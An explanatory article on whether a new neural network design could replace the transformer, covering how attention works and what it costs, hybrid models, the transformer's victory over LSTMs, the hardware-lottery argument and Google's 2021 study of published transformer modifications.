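# Post-transformer architectures: whether a new design could displace the transformer, and how large labs and small teams look for one

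## What a transformer does and what it would mean to replace it

A transformer is a neural network design for processing sequences, most often text. Google researchers introduced it in the 2017 paper "Attention Is All You Need" as a better way to do machine translation. Almost every leading AI model now builds on it, including those behind chatbots and coding agents. This kind of design, called an architecture, specifies which computations a network performs and in what order. It is separate from the training data and from the weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, so two companies can use the same architecture and end up with models of very different quality.

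Researchers have proposed successors to the transformer almost since the 2017 paper appeared. Most of the proposals try to reduce the computing resources needed to run it, which grow steeply as texts get longer, and several succeed. The transformer is still the standard against which everyone measures new designs. Whether it will remain so is partly a technical question and partly a question of what people would agree to call a replacement, which has caused trouble for a public bet between two researchers.

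### From text to the next word

Before a model processes a text, a program cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. At first the vector depends on little more than the token itself, so "bank" starts out the same whether it means a riverbank or a financial institution. The network's layers revise the vectors step by step, and the model predicts the next token from the last layer's vector at the end of the text. Attention layers, which carry information from one token to another, alternate with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

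To make a good guess at the next word in "Maria dropped the glass and it" ("broke", say), a model has to link "it" to "glass". Attention makes such links. The model multiplies each token's vector by three matrices of learned weights, which gives three shorter vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. The query is usually described as the information a token needs, the key as the information it can supply, and the value as the content that gets passed on, but training determines what the numbers encode. To process "it", the model compares the query of "it" with the key of every earlier token and of "it" itself. For each comparison, it multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. A large total means a good match.

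A function called softmax then turns the totals into positive weights that add up to 1. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each total and divides by the sum of the results. If the totals for "Maria", "glass" and "it" came to 1, 2 and 0, leaving the other words aside, the weights would be about 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. The layer's output for "it" is a mix of the three values in those proportions, so two thirds of it comes from "glass", and the model adds this mix to the vector for "it". For all tokens at once, the operation is

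Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in a query. The division by √d is there, as RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research institute, explains, to stop softmax from saturating, which would put nearly all the weight on a single token. In a model that writes text, a mask also sets the weight of every later token to zero, so that each prediction draws only on what came before. Every layer runs several copies of the whole operation side by side, each with its own matrices. These copies are the attention heads.

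The feed-forward layer is simpler and processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix that typically makes it several times longer, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix that restores the original length. Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which the layer contains many feed-forward blocks and only a few run for any one token.

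The last layer's output becomes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text, and runs again on the longer text to get the next. In training, the text already exists, so the model can predict the next token at every position at once. Recurrent networks, the older designs that read a text step by step and carry a running summary, could not do this because each step needed the result of the one before.

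### Two costs that grow with length

Attention gives the model direct access to every earlier token, and the computation and memory this requires grow with the number of tokens. In a talk published by Latent Space (2024), Dan Fu of Together AI said that when someone uploads a whole book, the model compares every word in it with every other word, which he called "kind of a brute forcing" of interpretation. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats computation and memory separately. While the model reads a prompt, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the prompt's length. While it writes, the stored data about earlier tokens grows in proportion to the length of the text so far.

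A text of n tokens has n(n + 1)/2 pairs to compare, counting each token's match with itself. That is about 500,000 pairs at 1,000 tokens and about 500 billion at a million, so a text a thousand times longer needs about a million times as many comparisons. Every attention head in every layer makes all of these comparisons. Even with only one head per layer, a 60-layer model would make about 30 trillion for a million-token text.

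A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they don't change as the text gets longer. The model saves them in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them for the whole text each time it generates a token. For example, a model with 60 layers that stores 1,024 key numbers and 1,024 value numbers per token in each layer, at 2 bytes per number, would need 60 × 2,048 × 2 = 245,760 bytes, or about 0.25 MB, for each token.

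| Length of text | Pairs to compare, per head and layer | Key-value cache |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | about 500,000 | 0.25 GB |
| 128,000 tokens | about 8.2 billion | 31 GB |
| 1,000,000 tokens | about 500 billion | 246 GB |

At a million tokens, the cache for one conversation would more than fill three graphics processors of 80 GB each, without counting the model's weights. Another user with a different document would need a separate cache. The model also has to read the entire cache to write each new token. A chip that reads 3 terabytes a second would need about 0.08 seconds per token for the reading alone, which limits the speed to about 12 tokens a second.

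Engineers have reduced the time and memory that attention needs without giving it up. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026) covers the main methods. One is to have several heads share one set of keys and values, which divides the size of the cache by the number of heads in each group. The illustrative model above already does this. If each of its 64 heads had its own 128 key numbers, its cache would be eight times larger, close to 2 terabytes. Another method, FlashAttention, reorders the calculation so that the chip moves less data and never stores the full table of weights. Its output is mathematically identical to that of ordinary attention, and the number of comparisons still grows with the square of the text's length. The effect of this growth varies with the model and the length of the text. In short texts the feed-forward layers do most of the arithmetic, while at 128,000 tokens,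 according to Singh, the comparisons can account for most of the cost of running the model. Tan and colleagues point out that a longer text also gives the model more irrelevant tokens to choose from, which can weaken its recall of distant material.

Other complaints apply to inputs of any length. A transformer's weights stay frozen after training, so using it does not lastingly improve it. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning, as they explain in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. A transformer also runs the same number of layers for every token, whether the next word is obvious or depends on a difficult calculation.

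### How researchers compare two designs

A more efficient design is worth having only if it predicts about as well as a transformer. The standard measure is the training loss. The loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 50% gives 0.69 and one of 25% gives 1.39. The training loss is the average over all tokens, and lower is better.

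A scaling law is an empirical formula for how the loss falls as training compute, data or model size grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a transformer follows

loss = 2.00 × C^(−0.05)

where C is training compute in multiples of a small test run. The test run itself reaches 2.00, and a run with twice the compute reaches 1.93. Now someone alters the architecture and gets 1.93 out of the test run with no extra compute. The alteration has a compute multiplier of 2, because it halves the compute needed for the same performance. A 3% improvement in loss looks like nothing much, but here it is worth half the training bill.

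A design's multiplier can change with scale. Suppose a rival follows 1.95 × C^(−0.045), which starts lower than the transformer's curve but falls more slowly. Its multiplier is about 1.7 in the test run, but the two designs tie at around 160 times that compute. At 1,000 times, the rival's multiplier is about 0.83, so it needs more compute than the transformer for the same result. A team that could afford only the test run would have seen a clear win. This is one reason labs are cautious about results from small models, and also why the transformer is hard to displace, since its curve is known over an enormous range. The newsletter TheSequence, in *Transformers or Not?* (2026), attributes the transformer's position to its unusually smooth improvement with more data and compute, not to elegance or efficiency.

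### Displacement and absorption

A new architectural idea can enter the leading models in three ways. It can produce a modified transformer, which keeps ordinary attention in its attention layers and changes the parts around it, as with shared keys or mixture of experts. It can produce a hybrid, which mixes ordinary attention layers with recurrent layers or with linear attention, a variant that drops the softmax so that the past fits into a summary of fixed size. Or it can produce a replacement, which has no ordinary attention. A modified transformer is a case of absorption, in which the transformer takes in the useful parts of the new idea. A replacement is a case of displacement, in which a new architecture takes over from the transformer. Hybrids are harder to classify, and much of the recent work has gone into them.

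Hybrids are attractive partly because they need a smaller cache. If only 15 of the illustrative model's 60 layers used ordinary attention, the cache at a million tokens would drop from 246 GB to about 61 GB, plus a small fixed amount for the summaries in the other 45. Quality can improve too. Li and Merrill (2026) compared the loss of Olmo 3, an open transformer, with that of Olmo Hybrid, its matched hybrid counterpart, on identical tokens after identical preceding text. According to Ai2, which built both models, the hybrid does better on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on tokens that depend on following what is going on, such as which person a pronoun refers to. Its lead almost disappears where the next token repeats something from earlier in the text, since the answer only has to be looked up, which attention does well. That would explain why designers keep some attention layers even when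 they want to reduce the memory attention uses.

Tan and colleagues at Alibaba found much the same in a review of 59 documented model releases from 14 families, up to September 2026. Layer-by-layer hybrids were spreading, but direct retrieval of individual past tokens persisted among 11 high-performing models with openly available weights. They chose the releases by hand and do not claim that the attention design caused any model's quality, so the review is evidence of what developers adopt rather than of what works best. The pattern looks much more like the transformer absorbing new designs than being displaced by them.

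### The wager that falls due on 1 January 2027

Jonathan Frankle, then a professor at Harvard, and Sasha Rush, of Cornell, bet on whether a "Transformer-like model" will still lead on "most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing" on January 1, 2027. Frankle bet that it will, and Rush bet that it won't. *Is attention all you need?*, on the prediction market Manifold, reproduces the proposition.

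Rush gave his reasons in a 2022 episode of the CS224U podcast, an interview with Chris Potts of Stanford. He had been impressed by S4, an early state space model (a modern kind of recurrent design). While preparing a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, he had also concluded that nothing important in the core had changed and that code from 2017 would still roughly work. He took the no side because he wanted to believe that someone in a small lab could come up with something radically new, but he said, "I think I'm going to lose this bet." Companies must plan years ahead and gather the compute to train very large models, so they avoid major changes, and a better architecture might exist without anyone risking a full-scale run on it. Chip makers also build for the transformer, which makes every alternative harder to try. Losing for those reasons would be little evidence that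 the transformer is the best possible design, and Rush described the bet as partly about the sociology of science.

Frankle, by then chief AI scientist at Databricks, returned to the subject in Unsupervised Learning's *Chief AI Scientist of Databricks Jonathan Frankle* (2024). According to TubeGraph's summary of the interview, he still felt very good about his side. He argued that good architectures are extremely hard to find, and that it took about a generation to get from the LSTM, the leading recurrent network, to the transformer. Because science moves in big leaps with long consolidation in between, he thought it "ahistorical" to expect something to replace the transformer at any moment. He conceded that nobody knows how far the LSTM might have gone with the same effort behind it. By most estimates, Rush, whom The Information Bottleneck's *The Future of Coding Agents with Sasha Rush*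 (2026) introduces as a researcher at the coding company Cursor and a Cornell professor, is less likely to win. The forecasting site Metaculus (2024) opened a question with nearly the same wording, and 19 forecasters put the transformer's chance at 98%.

What they were forecasting depends on the word "Transformer-like". A trader on Manifold reported asking Rush about mixture of experts and being told that a model whose experts are transformers is a transformer. Another trader asked about hybrids such as Jamba, which interleaves attention layers with layers of the state space model Mamba, and got no ruling. Other markets have had to write their own definitions, and the definitions conflict. Under Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, a model is a transformer if attention layers do most of the mixing of information between tokens, and linear attention counts as attention.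 Under Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture*, a "significant fusion" of a transformer with other components is enough to make a new architecture, as is text diffusion, which refines many tokens at once over several passes. Mixture of experts is not. That market also requires a new design to be good, but on the question of kind alone the two definitions sort models like this:

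| Model | If attention of any sort must do most of the mixing | If a significant fusion counts as new |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention with mixture of experts | Transformer | Transformer |
| Three linear-attention layers for each ordinary one | Transformer | Probably new |
| Three Mamba layers for each ordinary attention layer | Not a transformer | New |
| Text diffusion with attention layers throughout | Transformer | New |

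A hybrid that keeps ordinary attention layers is surely "Transformer-like" in the everyday sense, so Frankle would win the bet even if hybrids led every benchmark. Rush would need the stricter reading to win with a hybrid, and he has not pressed for it. When asked in 2022 whether a diffusion model built mostly from transformer blocks would count, he was unsure and said he would have to talk to Frankle. He would also need to know the architecture of the winning models. In the Latent Space talk, Fu switched his example of the uploaded book from Google's Gemini to Meta's Llama because outsiders did not necessarily know Gemini's architecture.

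## How the transformer replaced recurrent networks, 2017 to 2020

In the mid-2010s the leading translation and language systems were recurrent networks, mostly of a type called the LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. By 2020 the largest language models were transformers. Researchers have since measured how much better the transformer was by training LSTMs with modern methods. This work also gives some evidence on whether the transformer replaced the LSTM because it was a better design or because it suited the chips.

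### How an LSTM processes a sentence

An LSTM carries two vectors from token to token, a cell state c and a hidden state h. Their length stays the same however long the text gets. At each token, the network uses the token's vector and the previous hidden state to compute a forget gate f, an input gate i and an output gate o, whose entries lie between 0 and 1, and a candidate z, whose entries lie between −1 and 1. It then updates its states entry by entry:

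c(new) = f × c(old) + i × z

h(new) = o × tanh(c(new))

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1.

Suppose one entry of the cell state tracks whether the object under discussion is fragile. (Real entries seldom have such a clear meaning.) In "Maria dropped the glass and it", the entry might be 0.1 before "glass". At "glass" the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate 0.8 and the candidate 0.9, so the entry becomes 0.09 + 0.72 = 0.81. At "and" the forget gate is 0.95 and the input gate is near zero, which leaves about 0.77. The entry is still high when the network reaches "it", which raises the probability that the next word is "broke".

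An LSTM retains information well over a sentence but less well over a page. A forget gate that stays at 0.99 preserves 37% of an entry's value after 100 tokens and less than 1% after 500. The state's fixed length is also a limit, and *xLSTM*, a paper on a modernized LSTM, gives it as the reason LSTMs predict rare words poorly.

The bigger practical problem was training speed. Each step in a recurrent network needs the hidden state from the step before, so a 512-token passage takes 512 rounds of small calculations in sequence. A graphics processor has thousands of arithmetic units and is fast only when there is enough independent work to keep them busy. Engineers could train on many passages at once, but long passages soon filled the chip's memory.

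In *The Languini Kitchen*, Stanić, Ashley and colleagues (2023) compared the training speeds of a transformer and an LSTM on an Nvidia RTX 3090. A 12-layer transformer with about 110 million weights trained on 55,416 tokens a second. When they replaced its attention layers with LSTM layers, it trained on 1,462, about 38 times fewer. They ran the LSTM in a plain loop, and a specially written routine would have narrowed the gap, but any routine must wait for the result of one step before starting the next.

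### Attention without recurrence

In 2014, three years before the transformer, researchers added attention to recurrent translation systems so that the network could draw on every word of the source sentence, not only on a final summary. These systems still had to process words in order, because each step depended on the one before. The transformer, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), kept attention and removed recurrence.

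A layer computes the queries, keys and values of all tokens from the output of the layer below, which is already complete. The chip can therefore process the whole passage in parallel with a few large matrix multiplications, and the number of steps that must happen in order no longer depends on the length of the text. Attention also links any two words directly, while in a recurrent network information has to be preserved through every step between them. Removing the recurrence also removed information about word order, so the team restored it by adding to each token's vector a pattern of numbers that encodes its position.

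The computation in an attention layer grows with the square of the text's length, which later designs try to avoid, but on short texts it is less than in a recurrent layer. For n tokens and vectors of d numbers, an attention layer needs on the order of n² × d operations and a recurrent layer n × d². With a 50-token sentence and the 512 numbers per vector used in "Attention Is All You Need", that is about 1.3 million operations for attention and 13 million for recurrence. Attention needs fewer operations as long as the text has fewer tokens than the vector has numbers, which was nearly always true of sentences in translation.

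"Attention Is All You Need" had eight authors, who all did the work at Google, though Aidan Gomez belonged to the University of Toronto. They said that they had contributed equally and that their names were in random order. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with attention. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first transformers, and Noam Shazeer proposed scaled attention and multiple heads. Niki Parmar and Llion Jones tested many variants, and Łukasz Kaiser and Gomez rewrote the code, which greatly sped up the research.

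"Attention Is All You Need" tested the transformer on translation from English into German and French. It reported results in BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how much its wording overlaps with human translations.

| System | German BLEU | French BLEU | Training operations (German / French) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's LSTM system, single model | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ / 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
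| Google's LSTM system, several models combined | 26.30 | 41.16 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ / 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| ConvS2S, a convolutional network | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ / 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The base model trained in 12 hours on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 graphics processors, and the big model in 3.5 days. On translation into French, the big model beat the combined LSTM models using about one forty-eighth as many training operations. The base model scored below Google's single LSTM system on the same task, though with far less training. Google Translate had moved to that LSTM system only in 2016, and a model trained for a week or less on one machine could now beat it.

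### How OpenAI gained most from Google's design

OpenAI took up the transformer within a year. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2018) described the 12-layer transformer now known as GPT-1. The model was trained to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books, then trained briefly on each of a dozen language tasks, such as answering exam questions. It set new records on 9 of the 12. The researchers chose the transformer because they expected it to handle connections across long stretches of text better than a recurrent network. When they replaced it with an LSTM, the average score fell by 5.6 points.

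GPT-1 uses only the decoder, the half of the 2017 design that writes text. Google researchers had already published a decoder-only model that generated Wikipedia-style articles. BERT, Google's best-known transformer of 2018, uses the other half, the encoder, which processes a whole text at once and suits classification and search. Google began using BERT for search queries in October 2019. In 2020, three years after its own paper had declared recurrence unnecessary, Google put a transformer encoder into Google Translate but kept a recurrent network for writing out the translation.

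OpenAI meanwhile kept making its text-writing model larger. In January 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a paper mostly by OpenAI staff, showed that a transformer's loss fell along a smooth curve as compute grew, with no sign of departing from that curve at the upper end. This made a very large training run look worth paying for. GPT-3 followed within months, and *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) cites an estimate that training it cost more than $12 million. At the end of 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which became more popular than anyone had planned for.

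Google invented the design, tried the decoder-only version first and had more compute than OpenAI, but OpenAI still took the lead in the product that mattered most. All eight authors have left Google to start or join other companies. Google has since caught up with its own models and tightened its rules on what its researchers may publish. But secrecy alone probably would not have saved its lead, because OpenAI's particular contribution was the decision to keep scaling one simple kind of model, and Google could have made the same decision.

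### How large the advantage was

Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs on the same web text as their transformers, with the same 1,024-token context, and compared models with equal numbers of weights. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the beginning of a passage as well as the transformers did, but did worse on later ones. This fits the idea that a recurrent state has limited capacity and loses older information, though the comparison doesn't measure how much compute the transformer saved. At the time, some readers took the curves to mean that LSTMs scaled the same way as transformers, with a worse constant factor.

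It matters a great deal whether they were right, because a compute multiplier stays the same at every scale only if the two designs share an exponent. Suppose the old design's error falls as C^(−0.05) and the new one's as C^(−0.06), where C is compute in multiples of the point at which the two curves cross. To match the old design at C, the new one needs C^(5/6), so it saves a factor of C^(1/6). Next to a design with a constant threefold gain, it looks like this:

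| Compute, relative to the crossing point | Saving with a constant gain | Saving with the better exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 3 times | none (needs about 3 times more) |
| 1 | 3 times | none |
| 1,000 | 3 times | about 3 times |
| 1 million | 3 times | 10 times |
| 1 trillion | 3 times | 100 times |

A team with a small budget would reject the better design here, while one with a large budget would gain a larger advantage from it as it bought more chips.

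In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), based mainly at MIT, tested which kind of gain the transformer had brought. They trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same collection of web text, and tuned the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) separately for each design. They estimated that no model can reduce the loss below 1.9, since even a perfect predictor can't know exactly which word comes next, and subtracted this amount from every loss. The remaining error was proportional to compute, counted in arithmetic operations, raised to the power −0.093 for the transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM.

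With those exponents, the transformer's compute saving over the LSTM roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a remaining error of 3.4, and 29 times less to reach 2.5. At 2017 compute levels, the estimated saving is about 77 times. Extending the estimate to 2023 levels, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, gives a saving of 352 times for early transformers over LSTMs.

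They also built a transformer with four later improvements undone, including a change to how it encodes position. Its exponent was −0.089, almost the same as the modern version's, so the improvements had lowered the curve without making it much steeper. On a logarithmic scale, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the efficiency gains that the group could reconstruct for 2012 to 2023.

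The 352 is less reliable than the 7.9 and the 29 because it rests on curves fitted from 10¹⁶ operations upward and extended about a million times further. If the gap between the exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the group's estimate of the total gain from all improvements, 3,360 times, could range from 485 to 35,860. The passages were only 128 tokens long, which probably makes the LSTM look better, given what Kaplan and colleagues found about later tokens. Other factors work against the LSTM. Its training signal reached back only 32 tokens, and Gundlach and colleagues concede that years of tuning have gone into scaling transformers and very little into LSTMs.

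Their result seems to contradict Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who fitted statistical models to published results in *Algorithmic progress in language models* and judged progress through changing exponents to be negligible. The conflict is smaller than it looks because Ho and colleagues tested for exponents that drift steadily over time. Such a test could easily miss a single jump around 2017, especially when hardly anyone had trained a large LSTM to compare. The two studies agree that the exponent barely moved after 2017. If that is right, a successor that repeated the transformer's success would need a steeper curve, and nobody has shown one in a leading model.

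### Whether the chips decided it

Hooker, then a researcher at Google, used the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better. Her main example is deep learning. Most of its components existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at the large matrix multiplications it needs, and it became successful only after researchers began using graphics chips made for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later another team did the same job with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

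She does not discuss LSTMs, but her argument seems at first to fit them well. They ran 38 times slower than transformers on the same chip, and researchers who can try an idea 38 times more often will improve it sooner. On a machine that did one thing at a time, the LSTM would not have had this disadvantage.

Suitability for graphics chips does not fully explain the transformer's lead. If it did, the lead would vanish when measured in arithmetic operations instead of hours, but Gundlach and colleagues counted operations and found that the lead remained and was still growing. The 2017 translation results also show that being easy to run in parallel was not enough to win. ConvS2S, a convolutional network, also processed all positions in parallel, yet the base transformer beat it on German translation with about a third of the operations.

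Stanić and colleagues took the opposite approach and changed the LSTM to suit the chip. The gates in their "quasi-LSTM" depend only on the current token, not on the previous hidden state. Only a multiplication and an addition per entry still link each step to the next, and the program can write these out for 16 tokens and compute them together. This raised the speed to 11,143 tokens a second, about a fifth of the transformer's. They then trained both designs on books, with time limits of 6 to 96 hours on the same chip.

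The transformer was better at every budget. At 96 hours its normalized perplexity, a measure derived from the loss on which lower is better, was 2.03, against 2.22 for the quasi-LSTM. The quasi-LSTM improved faster as the budget grew, and the fitted curves cross at roughly 50,000 hours, more than 500 times the longest run. The paper also states that the quasi-LSTM overtakes the transformer after about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, but the scores it lists don't support this. The quasi-LSTM scored 2.215 after 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, while the transformer had reached 2.197 after only 1.5 × 10¹⁸. The quasi-LSTM's faster improvement is the opposite of what Gundlach and colleagues found for the ordinary LSTM, and neither group trained at a large enough scale to settle the question.

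"Lottery" is also an odd word for what happened in 2017, because the transformer's designers knew which chips they had and deliberately fitted the design to them. Vaswani and colleagues considered two common ways of comparing a query with a key, and chose multiplication because existing matrix code made it much faster. It worked less well for long vectors, so they divided by √d to correct this. On this evidence, the chips explain much of how quickly the transformer won, but less of why it was better.

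Hooker's argument may apply more strongly to designs that come after the transformer. She estimated that a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and noted that hardware makers need a use for it that lasts more than three years, so they build for models that already have a market. She cites capsule networks, an alternative design for recognizing images, which ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the accelerators made for mainstream networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) extends this concern to the transformer, and names text diffusion as a design that could be better in the long run but still lose for lack of efficient hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can create a market for new chips by writing algorithms for them while they are still in development. Modern recurrent designs such as Mamba instead fit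 existing chips, because they remove the dependence that forced the LSTM to process a sequence one step at a time during training.

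## Google's 2021 test of published transformer improvements

The transformer has changed little since 2017. By early 2021 researchers had published dozens of modifications, usually with experiments that showed a gain, but the most widely used models contained few of them. Either the original design was close to perfect, or the gains did not hold outside the experiments that produced them. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tried to find out which in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* The team of sixteen did the work at Google and included Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's designers.

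### One codebase, 51 variants

The team rebuilt the modifications in a single codebase, Mesh TensorFlow, and compared them with the same baseline. Their main results cover 51 variants. Some made small changes, such as using a different non-linear function in the feed-forward layer. Others shared one set of weights across all layers, or replaced attention with convolutions, which mix only neighboring tokens.

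The baseline had 223 million weights, with 12 layers to read the input and 12 to write the output. It already included two accepted changes to the 2017 design. It normalized vectors (rescaled them to keep their values in a stable range) before each layer instead of after, and it encoded the distance between tokens instead of their absolute positions. With a few exceptions, the team kept either the number of weights or the number of operations in each variant close to the baseline's.

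The team trained each model on about 34 billion tokens of web text by having it fill in missing passages. They then trained it further on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests; XSum, a set of news articles to summarize in one sentence each; and WebQuestions, a set of factual questions to answer from memory. They also trained a separate copy of each model from scratch to translate English into German. The team kept training settings such as the learning rate the same for nearly every variant, because they wanted improvements that work without special tuning.

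The paper highlights every score above the baseline's but sets no single pass mark, so the number of variants that "improve" the transformer depends heavily on which score one picks. Of the 51 variants, 28 beat the baseline on SuperGLUE, 15 beat it on final training loss, and only six beat it on the loss and all four tasks.

| Model | Final loss | SuperGLUE | XSum | WebQuestions | Translation (BLEU) |
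|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.838 | 71.66 | 17.78 | 23.02 | 26.62 |
| GeGLU | 1.792 | 75.96 | 18.27 | 24.87 | 26.87 |
| ReGLU | 1.803 | 76.17 | 18.36 | 24.87 | 27.02 |
| SwiGLU | 1.789 | 76.00 | 18.20 | 24.34 | 27.02 |
| RMSNorm | 1.821 | 75.45 | 17.94 | 24.07 | 27.14 |
| Mixture of experts | 1.785 | 74.55 | 18.13 | 24.08 | 26.94 |
| Switch Transformer | 1.758 | 75.38 | 18.02 | 26.19 | 26.81 |

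The SuperGLUE scores probably make every variant look better against the baseline than it is, because the baseline's 71.66 may have come from an unlucky run. One variant, which replaced the baseline's non-linear function with a smoother one called GeLU, scored 75.79 even though it finished with exactly the same loss as the baseline.

GeGLU, ReGLU and SwiGLU are gated feed-forward layers that differ only in their non-linear function. A gated layer starts by multiplying the token's vector by two separate matrices, instead of the one in an ordinary layer. It then applies the non-linear function to one of the results and multiplies the two results entry by entry, so that one scales the other. RMSNorm is a simpler normalization that divides a vector by the typical size of its entries without first subtracting their average. The Switch Transformer is a mixture of experts that sends each token to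 a single expert. It had 1.1 billion weights, five times as many as the baseline, but did about the same number of operations.

Five of these six (all but RMSNorm) came from papers that Shazeer had written or co-written. He also led the development of Mesh TensorFlow. Perhaps he is unusually good at finding improvements, or perhaps his ideas did best in the code he had built them in. Narang and colleagues wrote more generally that the successful changes tended to be minor, to need extra weights or time, or to come from the codebase in which the team ran the test.

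### The team's explanations

Narang and colleagues considered five explanations for the failures and rejected four. An unusual codebase was unlikely to be the cause, since Mesh TensorFlow had produced leading results. The choice of tasks also seemed an unlikely cause, since they covered most of what people used transformers for. To rule out mistakes in their code, the team wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all confirmed that the team had implemented their method correctly.

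The objection that the variants needed individual tuning is harder to dismiss. The team tested it only on the Universal Transformer, which runs the same layer repeatedly and had a loss of 2.40 early in training, against the baseline's 2.182. Of 25 other configurations, two improved on 2.40. The best reached 2.265, still worse than the baseline, mainly by cutting the number of loops from 16 to 2, which removes most of what makes the design distinctive. The team also argued that if tuning were the problem, a few variants should have happened to work well with the shared settings, but very few did.

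That left the explanation that transformer modifications often do not transfer between implementations and tasks. The best evidence for it comes from repeating the pretraining and the three follow-up tasks with a slightly different baseline, which learned a separate vector for each position instead of encoding distances. Of the six modifications that had beaten the first baseline on everything, only GeGLU, SwiGLU and the Switch Transformer did so again. ReGLU, mixture of experts and RMSNorm each lost to the new baseline on at least one task, even though RMSNorm is a change to normalization, which has no obvious connection to how the model encodes position.

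### Rankings that change with scale

The 2021 study tested the improvements at one model size. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues tested whether its results would hold at other sizes. They trained more than 100 models of ten architectures, from 15 million to 40 billion weights, in much the same setup. Several of them had worked on the earlier study.

| Training loss by size class | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | XL |
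|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (16 million to 2.9 billion weights) | 2.47 | 2.02 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 2.04 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| Transformer with gated feed-forward layers | 2.35 | 1.97 | 1.71 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| Performer | 2.88 | 2.44 | 2.23 | 2.16 | not listed |

The Evolved Transformer, designed by an automated search, beat the ordinary transformer at the smallest size and lost at every larger one. The Performer, an early form of linear attention, was worse even at the smallest size and improved little as it grew. Between the base and large sizes, roughly three times as much computation lowered its loss by 0.07, compared with 0.14 for the transformer. When the team fitted a line to each architecture's performance against compute, the ordinary transformer had the steepest slope of the ten, although other designs beat it at particular sizes. The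 team advised caution about using a design that changes attention drastically for an expensive training run.

These slopes partly reflect how the models were trained. Every model trained for the same number of steps whatever its size, and Tay and colleagues warn that they scaled up their largest Switch Transformer badly. The gated layers are also a reason not to trust the result too far, because their advantage had vanished by the largest size in the table, yet almost every leading open model now uses them.

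### The changes that became standard

By 2026, open transformers typically used SwiGLU feed-forward layers, RMSNorm, keys and values shared between heads, and rotary positions. Rotary positions, which appeared shortly after the 2021 test, rotate each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position, so the match between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. Narang and colleagues had already found that encoding distance helped. Three schemes that did so cut the loss from 1.865 to about 1.84 and raised SuperGLUE by more than four points compared with the baseline, which used learned positions.

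None of these parts replaces attention, so they are all cases of absorption. So is mixture of experts, the other survivor in wide use. A small test could also have missed some of them. *Architectural Trade-offs in Small Language Models Under Compute Constraints* (2025) found no gain from rotary positions in very small transformers.

### How a small win disappears

Suppose a team invents a new layer, and a model of 100 million weights that uses it beats an ordinary transformer of the same size. That result could be meaningless for several reasons.

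**The team tuned its own design harder.** Inventors adjust their method until it works and often copy the baseline's settings from an older paper. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) documented this for optimizers, the rules that adjust a network's weights during training. Several papers had claimed that a new optimizer doubled training speed compared with a baseline that used GPT-3's recipe. Changing only that baseline's learning rate made it up to twice as fast for a model of 100 million weights. Against a well-tuned baseline, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast.

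The problem is worst in the small models that most researchers can afford to train. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tried random training settings on models of several sizes. Only 7.9% of settings came close to the best achievable loss at 4 million weights, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A team that tries four random settings for its baseline therefore has about a 28% chance of finding a good one at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger.

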